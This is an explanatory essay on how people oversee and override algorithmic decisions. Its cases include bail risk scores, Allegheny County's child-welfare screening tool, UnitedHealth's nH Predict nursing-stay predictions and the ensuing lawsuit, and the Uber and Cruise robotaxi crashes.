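The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar kinds of defendants, so a count of overrides, which some banks keep for their models, could not have identified them. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting money bail, the successful judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, and became harsher after hearing a case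 in which a different defendant had committed a violent offence while on release.

Overrides can also prevent a reform from having its intended effect. In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. According to a report from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool. It rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The 33-point gap measures how much of the intended change judges declined to make, but their decisions were not necessarily mistakes, because some of the defendants they kept in jail might have committed new crimes if released.

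Kentucky judges already had the risk scores before 2011, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could isolate the effect of adding a recommendation. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50%. The change in releases was smaller, partly because some defendants with money bail can pay it and go free anyway. Albright argues that judges became more lenient because the legislature that designed the recommendation would share the blame if a released defendant committed a violent crime.

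Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score. Albright attributes this mainly to differences between judges, since judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the lenient recommendations. She notes that the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that uneven responses across Kentucky could widen racial gaps.

*Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resist risk scores, describes a Virginia tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. Many judges didn't follow it, which limited the harm. But the same judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with equal scores.

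### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues found that staff narrowed the racial gap in the tool's recommendations. If the county had automatically investigated every report with a score of 15 or more, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The staff's decisions produced a gap of nine points.

Most staff said they did not base decisions on race. Several thought the tool gave too high a score to families who often used public services, and too low a score to families who could pay for private ones. Since Black families in the county have more contact with public agencies, correcting for this would narrow the racial gap even if no one intended it to. Some staff also took account of bias in who gets reported. One caseworker described a white teenager with severely damaged teeth whose dentist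 had known for years but had not reported it.

In April 2022 the county told the researchers that their data contained errors, including faulty identifiers for individual children, and sent them a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the new data. The table gives the shares of Black and white children investigated, with the gap in percentage points.

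| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | 71.0% and 51.0%; gap 20.0 | 67.9% and 50.0%; gap 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% and 52.8%; gap 9.0 | 50.2% and 43.1%; gap 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2%; gap 11.3 | 50.5% and 42.7%; gap 7.8 |

The main comparison still held after the data were corrected, but a finding about accuracy reversed. The automatic rule was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff in the original data and two points less accurate in the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can establish which is more accurate.

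Staff reduced the gap that an automatic rule would have created, but the last row of the table shows that the gap in the corrected data was almost the same before and after the county introduced the tool.

Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with an automatic rule "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the launch, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the launch, reports involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, where investigation was the default and staff needed approval to override it, the tool reduced the gap by six points, or 65%.

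Their results therefore favour limiting discretion at high scores, while those of Cheng and colleagues favour keeping it. Both can be true, since staff who use the tool may do better than either an automatic rule or staff without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues' comparison is more useful to a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool, but two of the three researchers helped to develop this one. In their yearly figures, the overall gap also partly widened again after its initial fall, although the reduction lasted among the highest scores.

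A smaller gap could also mean that the county was treating everyone equally badly. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore counted cases in which staff declined to investigate a report and a child entered foster care within six months. These cases became 22% less common for white children and 11% less common for Black children. Investigations that did not confirm maltreatment fell by 18% for both groups.

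### Does a right to override excuse a bad tool?

Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people often cannot do what these policies expect of them, so the policies make flawed tools seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors blame front-line staff for errors. He would instead require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the tool. His criticism also applies to laws such as the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

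Experiments partly support him. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and a colleague in which people predicted how defendants would behave. Those who saw an algorithm's advice did better than those who did not, but still did worse than the algorithm. The review also cites a trial in which judges followed a pretrial score 70% of the time, and several 2025 studies in which people frequently overrode AI recommendations. The danger is therefore both that people follow a system blindly and that they reject its advice after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call the second tendency algorithm aversion.

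De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task partly determines whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion. Much of the research on automation bias concerns diagnosis or machine faults, where someone could in principle find the right answer at the time. Algorithm aversion appears mostly in forecasts about people, where even a good system is often wrong. A hospital and a probation office may therefore need different safeguards.

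A field experiment in another child-protection agency had more encouraging results. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, gave workers access to a risk score for randomly chosen reports, but no default decision. Racial gaps in investigations narrowed among children with low scores. An earlier version of the study, summarised by Rittenhouse and colleagues, also found fewer hospital stays for child injuries when workers could see the score. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation. Only 4% of the children in the agency's caseload were Black, so the results on race may not carry over to Allegheny. The experiment also did not test whether workers notice when a score is wrong.

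The Allegheny fault partly answers Green's argument. Staff corrected for many of the scores that were too low, whereas an automatic system would have applied the wrong scores to every family. Allegheny County's page on the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* also lists two outside evaluations, one of how staff used the tool and one of its effects, and the Stanford team that studied the effects has since completed a second phase (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). But the results of these evaluations came after the launch, and Green wants the evidence beforehand.

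The fault also illustrates his point that overrides can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. Staff worked around wrong scores for about 16 months, one family at a time, while the fault remained. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected it if the screen had displayed the model's inputs. The county already required supervisors to record why they had rejected a mandatory label. Someone assigned to compare those reasons with the family records might have noticed that the software was counting past events as zero.

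### Information, training and time

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the staff's success largely to information that the model did not use. When the software treated a family's history as blank, workers could still read it in the same county records. They had also heard the caller describe the allegation. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result from medicine, where AI predictions improved radiologists' average accuracy only when the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

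The workers had also learned to assess families before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without a score, and they had enough time to do it. Workers can easily lose that time when an agency expects software to speed up its work. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green gives tight schedules and heavy caseloads as reasons human oversight fails.

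These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them separately in Allegheny. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the workers' training or the time they had, and they ask whether workers who join after the launch will be as good at noticing a wrong score.

The county still uses the risk-scoring tool, now in its third version. This version predicts only entry into foster care and does not use race as an input. Under the rules that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, a score above 17 triggers a "High Risk Protocol" if at least one child is 16 or younger. The screen displays the protocol's name instead of the number, so a worker cannot tell an 18 from a 20. Staff still need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. If the score is below 11 and no child is under 12, the tool recommends not investigating, and staff can reject that recommendation without approval.

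Staff can therefore override the tool more easily to investigate a family than to leave one alone. That makes sense if missing a child in danger is the worse error, but it makes families whose scores are too high more dependent on a supervisor who is willing to disagree. The county could test newer staff with planted errors, as Anthropic could test its reviewers, provided it also counts the correct scores that staff reject.

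## UnitedHealth and the prediction of nursing-care stays

Older Americans who leave hospital after a stroke or a serious fracture often need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists treat them daily. Traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people over 65, typically covers up to 100 days of this care. Many people instead choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private insurer provides the benefits and decides how long to keep paying. The largest of these insurers is UnitedHealthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group. Since July 2019, UnitedHealthcare has relied on naviHealth to manage nursing stays with the help of an AI system called nH Predict. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020.

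Staff at naviHealth can override the system's prediction, much as call workers in Allegheny County can reject a risk score. But former employees say that staff could lose their jobs for doing so.

### How the tool works and where people decide

In 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated nH Predict in a series of articles reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. The tool takes a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and looks for similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates how long the patient will stay in nursing care and gives a target discharge date.

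The estimate reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that people also leave nursing homes because they cannot pay or have poor insurance, Futurism reports. The estimate is an average, so it tends to be too short for patients sicker than others with the same profile. When STAT asked about accuracy, naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the predicted discharge dates.

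UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes how care coordinators and medical directors divide coverage decisions. About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, review ongoing stays and use nH Predict to help choose the date of each review. On that date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians. Only a medical director can deny coverage.

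On paper, these rules favour the patient, because a coordinator can extend a stay alone but needs a physician to end payment.

### The 1% target

In 2022 naviHealth told coordinators to keep nursing-home stays within 3% of the prediction, according to Futurism. Internal documents obtained by STAT show a 2023 target of 1%, which is about four hours for a predicted stay of 17 days. The target made no allowance for differences in patients' health, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

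A coordinator might have more room if naviHealth measured the total across all their patients. If 30 patients had predicted stays of 17 days each, the total would be 510 days, and the coordinator could exceed it by about five days. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. One such patient would use about three times the coordinator's allowance, and the coordinator would have to send others home early to stay within it.

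Former employees told STAT that coordinators who missed the 1% target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals. Others described pressure before the target existed. In 2021, managers questioned whether staff who repeatedly tried to extend stays needed retraining.

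Physicians did not always correct the problem. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that medical reviewers had cut off patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its reviewers to read every document in a case.

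The evidence for the target is stronger than the evidence for how naviHealth enforced it. The target appears in the company's own documents, but the accounts of discipline come from a few former employees, most of them anonymous. These accounts cannot show how often naviHealth punished people across a workforce of about 2,000 coordinators. Several of the former employees also found the tool useful for understanding what a patient would need, and objected only to how managers applied it.

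An insurer has legitimate reasons to examine extensions. Nursing homes have long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and overrides can add errors, as the studies of bail decisions found. But the insurer can review whether each extension was justified, whereas a target for agreement with the prediction counts every extension against the coordinator, justified or not.

Such a target can also make the tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose the tool predicts 17 days for each of 100 patients, but 20 of them need 25 days. If coordinators extend those 20 stays, the records will show 20 predictions that were eight days too short. If everyone leaves on day 17, all 100 predictions will appear correct. If the company then adds those stays to the database, the tool will keep predicting 17 days for similar patients, even though some need longer.

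### The company's answer

UnitedHealth maintains that the tool guides care and does not decide coverage. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". In its court memorandum, UnitedHealth Group cites sworn statements that medical directors assess each patient individually under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. It also offered to produce documents showing that it does not pay medical directors according to how many requests they approve or deny.

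The prediction could still shape the outcome even if all of this is true. Coordinators choose the review date with the tool's help, assemble the records and decide whether to press for more days. A coordinator who fears missing a target may refer a patient for denial whom they would otherwise have kept in care, and the medical director will see the file that coordinator prepared.

At least one case also casts doubt on the claim that physicians do not rely on the tool. In 2019 nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of nursing care. Records obtained by STAT show that a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate when asserting that she no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, while she still could not dress or use the toilet without help. The insurer was not UnitedHealth, which had not yet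 bought naviHealth.

### The lawsuit

In November 2023, the family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth together with other patients and families. UnitedHealthcare had stopped paying for Lokken's care after about 19 days. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), his family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

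In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Morbey, 2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to dictate coverage and punished employees who departed from it. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage, and no court has yet ruled on the question.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the plaintiffs can try to prove that the company broke that promise.

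UnitedHealth then resisted producing records of the coordinators' performance measures, arguing that they were irrelevant because coordinators cannot deny coverage. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed. Her *Order* (2026), issued on 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined, going back to November 2017. The documents also cover the period before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can check whether incentives changed.

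Elkins also ordered UnitedHealth to identify the members of its internal AI Review Board and produce the board's documents on nH Predict. The company had argued that these, too, were irrelevant. UnitedHealth did not have to produce the tool's source code or underlying data. The order does not decide whether the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

The plaintiffs also claim that they overpaid for their insurance, since their premiums were supposed to pay for decisions by clinicians. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the company had known about the overpayment claim since 2023 and had waited too long to raise this defence. Georgetown Law lists an amended answer from UnitedHealth on 4 September and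 a new scheduling order on 18 September.

In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, though later orders may have moved those dates. The caption of UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that five of the eight named plaintiffs were estates by August.

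The plaintiffs also cite a Senate investigation. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the report by the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay, rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise coincided with the use of nH Predict, but naviHealth was also hiring more clinical staff and standardising their training at the time. The figures cover prior authorisation, in which the insurer decides whether to pay before care begins, so they do not measure how often the insurer cut stays short.

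### What appeals can and cannot show

An appeal is a second form of override, in which the patient asks someone to overturn the insurer's decision. The patient has no performance target to meet, but an appeal comes late, takes effort and often costs the patient money.

Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and nH Predict estimated a 15-day stay. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, while staff were still moving her with a hoist. She lost her first two appeals and had a bill of almost $40,000 by the time a judge ruled in late November that the insurer should pay in full. Gary Bent's wife won appeals against two denials in July 2022, but naviHealth issued a third within days. She lost the appeal against that one, and he went home with a fever that turned out to be bacterial meningitis.

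News reports and social media posts often give nH Predict an "error rate" of 90%. Potter explains that this figure comes from the complaint and is the share of appealed denials that were eventually reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 9,980.

If *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, then the overall share of wrong denials is:

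*ar* + (1 − *a*)*u*

This assumes that every appeal reached the right result. The insurer's figures give *a* and *r*, but *u* is unknown, and *u* matters most when few people appeal. The table uses figures from the complaint and a June 2026 federal report.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong (assumed) | All wrong denials if 0.2% appeal and 90% win | All wrong denials if 18% appeal and 95% win |
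|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 95% | 95% | 95% |

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make *u* lower than *r*. But illness, confusion and fear of the bill also stop some patients with strong cases from appealing.

Even the overall share of wrong denials would not measure the tool's error rate. A physician may depart from the prediction when denying care, and an insurer may reverse a denial on appeal because it received new documents. Patients seldom appeal when the tool predicts too long a stay.

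*Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. According to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The American Hospital Association says naviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials.

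These results are a good reason to re-examine how naviHealth decides on admissions, but poor evidence about nH Predict, because UnitedHealth Group says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation in May 2023.

### Medicare's rule and state laws

The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published a rule in April 2023 on how Medicare Advantage insurers make coverage decisions. Since January 2024, the rule has required these insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's history, clinical notes and physician's recommendations. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review any denial for lack of medical necessity before the insurer issues it. Insurers must also have a committee that reviews their coverage policies every year.

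CMS guidance from February 2024 applies the rule to tools like nH Predict. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end payment based on the prediction alone and must first reassess the patient. CMS later proposed further safeguards for insurers' use of AI, but left them out of the rule it finalised in April 2025.

Several states have passed their own laws. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's AI tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. A 2025 Texas law prohibits automated systems from making such denials, even in part. An Arizona law in effect since July 2026 requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement.

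These state laws probably do little for the patients in the Lokken case, because federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, apart from licensing and solvency rules. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* reports that Tunheim rejected claims under state insurance law but allowed those based on the company's own contract.

Requiring a clinician to decide also does not prevent the pressure that naviHealth's former staff described. An insurer could have a physician sign every denial and still rank its coordinators by how closely their patients' stays match the prediction. A regulator would need records of how the insurer treats its clinicians to find out whether they are free to disagree with the prediction.

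### Records that would reveal the pressure

| Record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Override rate for each employee, by month | Overrides fall when the target tightens, although patients are no healthier |
| Targets, appraisals, bonuses and disciplinary files | Staff gain by agreeing with the prediction or lose by departing from it |
| Time that physicians spend on each case | They decide faster than anyone could read the file |
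| Results of appeals, by reason and reviewer | The same kind of denial keeps failing, but the insurer does not change its practice |
| Outside review of a random sample of unappealed denials | Independent clinicians would have approved many of them |

A low override rate can mean that the tool is accurate or that staff are afraid to override it. Comparing the rates before and after a change in targets can help to show which. If coordinators extended 12% of stays under a 3% target and only 2% under a 1% target, with similar patients in both years, the tighter target would be the most likely explanation.

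Time per case is easier to interpret. A physician who decides 30 cases in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, or about three seconds a page if the file is 300 pages long. Potter reports that the complaint in a separate lawsuit, against the insurer Cigna, alleges that physicians denied claims in batches at about one a second.

Only the last record in the table would supply the missing *u*. An insurer would have to pay for that record, and might then have to pay for the care it had wrongly denied.

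Disciplinary files may be the hardest to use. UnitedHealth Group told the court that naviHealth keeps its personnel records in at least three databases and has no central store searchable by keyword. Managers' notes are not part of those records, and informal reprimands may not be either. If a manager warned a coordinator by phone about long stays, the only trace in the files might be a drop in her number of extensions.

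## Two robotaxi crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Someone supervising a self-driving car may have two seconds to react, while staff in Allegheny County and at naviHealth had minutes or days to question a prediction. KPBS (2019) reported that on 18 March 2018 a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman about 20 feet along a street in San Francisco.

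Both cars recorded their crashes in detail. Uber also had video of its operators at work, but managers rarely watched it. At Cruise, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, yet the company did not mention it when briefing regulators that day.

### The crash in Tempe

The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's software, which did all the driving along a mapped route. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator named in Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. The times in the table come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

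| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
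| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path; suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | Steering |

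Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

### Why braking depended on the operator

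Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. If avoiding a collision required very abrupt braking, or braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator during that second. It then braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

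The delay mattered. When it began, the car was travelling at about 43 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. Police tests found that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. The stopping distance *d* depends on the speed *v* and the deceleration *a*:

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* = 19.3² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21 metres

The car was roughly that far from Herzberg. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

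The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber turned both off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a track test in Britain, the standard car also either missed a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved the conflicts by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on the brake commands, and it left the Volvo system on.

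### One operator and few checks

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road while the other person followed the software on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The NTSB concluded that this change gave the driver more to do and removed a second observer. A colleague in the passenger seat would also have reminded the driver to pay attention.

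People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails. This loss of attention, which researchers call automation complacency, gets worse as the machine improves. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. On the night of the crash, her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed she had not.

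Uber had a camera pointed at Vasquez. Managers said they spot-checked such recordings at random, but also that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody could tell how many checks it had taken to find those 18. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash.

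Random checks would have worked much better here than on Anthropic's test transcripts, where the intrusions were extremely rare. Suppose an operator watches television on one shift in five. A manager who views ten minutes from each of ten randomly chosen shifts has an 89% chance of picking at least one of those shifts. If the operator looks down as often as Vasquez did that night, ten minutes is more than enough to notice. It is not known whether she had done the same on earlier shifts, but 18 violations should have prompted Uber to check its other operators.

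Nobody at Uber's self-driving division had safety as their main job. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. After the crash, the company created a safety department, returned to two operators per car and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

### Who answered for Herzberg's death

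The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter their complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's impairment by drugs, her crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

In March 2019 an Arizona county attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors did not charge any of Uber's managers.

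The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

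The Tempe case fits the part about blame. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although other people had chosen to delay the braking, turn off Volvo's system, remove the second operator and not to watch the recordings. The software's alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to act on.

The part about control fits less well. The steering wheel and brakes worked, the road had street lighting, and nothing blocked the operator's view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Uber had trained her for this kind of hazard and banned phones. Complacency can explain drifting attention, but she chose to stream a show for the whole trip.

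Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame, but not all of it. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's braking system would probably have saved Herzberg. Uber had relied on one person to do a job that people are known to do badly, and it had already dismissed nine operators for the same lapse. By Sterz and colleagues' test for responsibility, Uber's managers had the power to change this and knew enough to see the need.

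### The crash in San Francisco

Cruise's taxi had nobody in the driver's seat. At about 9:29 p.m., a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a junction against the signal and threw her into the taxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, then stopped. According to Cruise, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then pulled out of traffic, as it usually did after a minor collision, dragging the woman underneath it. It stopped after about 20 feet, when it detected interference with a tyre. It could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop.

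Cruise had remote staff who could communicate with the car, but they did not have time to override it before the manoeuvre ended.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how the company had dealt with regulators. The firm examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies and driverless passenger services (Cruise, 2024). The table shows that the facts spread quickly inside the company on 3 October but took longer to reach people outside it.

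| Time | Inside Cruise | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video showing the dragging is ready, but nobody gets a notification | Nothing about the dragging |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells a chat channel with 77 members that the car moved after the collision | Nothing about the dragging |
| 6:00–6:45 a.m. | More than 100 people, including senior leaders, attend meetings that discuss the dragging | Nothing about the dragging |
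| 10:30 a.m. | Staff brief the federal vehicle-safety regulator | Video cuts out; staff do not mention the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Staff brief the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Staff do not mention the dragging; accounts of the video differ |
| 1:40 p.m. | Staff send the video to the federal regulator | The regulator has the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | A paralegal files the first written federal report | The report omits the dragging |
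| 3:30 p.m. | Staff play the video to city transport, police and fire officials | Officials notice the dragging and ask about it |

At a preparatory meeting, the staff due to meet the federal regulator discussed the dragging, which is described in the notes as the "biggest issue". They had drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it, but they planned to play the video and wait for questions. The connection failed, so the officials did not see the dragging and could not ask about it.

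Cruise had a far better record of what its car had done than of what its staff had seen and shown to others. The DMV says the video it was shown ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees at that meeting remembered playing the full version, but one did not, and a search of the presenter's computer could not settle the matter. Cruise's incident database recorded which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs of the scene, one of which showed a trail of blood.

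Cruise was preoccupied with early news reports that wrongly blamed its car for the first collision. Its press staff kept telling journalists well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. By then, senior members of the press team knew this was false.

### Who was responsible for telling regulators

Federal rules required a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left this mainly to the paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first report. A senior lawyer who did know had to approve the report, but nobody discussed adding the dragging to it. Before the second report, due after ten days, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the crash and on the woman's condition. One replied that there were none, referring only to the woman's condition, and the paralegal reported that nothing had changed.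 Cruise first included the dragging in the third report, on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that "there was no captain of the ship". No person or team took charge of giving regulators a complete account, and the people who briefed regulators changed from meeting to meeting. Some employees first saw the full video when they showed it to officials. The law firm placed the main responsibility on senior lawyers and government-affairs staff rather than the engineer whose internet connection had failed. The engineer and the paralegal were the people closest to the failed disclosures and would have been convenient scapegoats, which makes this finding relevant to Elish's argument.

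The review also found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It noted that Cruise sent one agency the full video the day after the crash and showed it to city officials. However, the firm was working for Cruise and its owner and did not interview the regulators. Several employees also recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

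### The permit, the penalties and the end of the service

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise did not send the DMV the full video until 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California, on the grounds that the cars might respond unsafely after hitting a pedestrian and that Cruise had withheld information. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles to change the software and cut 24% of its workforce. Eleven employees directly or indirectly involved in the briefings left the company.

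Cruise offered to pay the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 in January 2024 and eventually paid $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay the federal vehicle-safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. The Justice Department had also been investigating, Smart Cities Dive reported. That November, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, an admission that went further than Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. It accepted a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that let it avoid trial if it kept to the terms.

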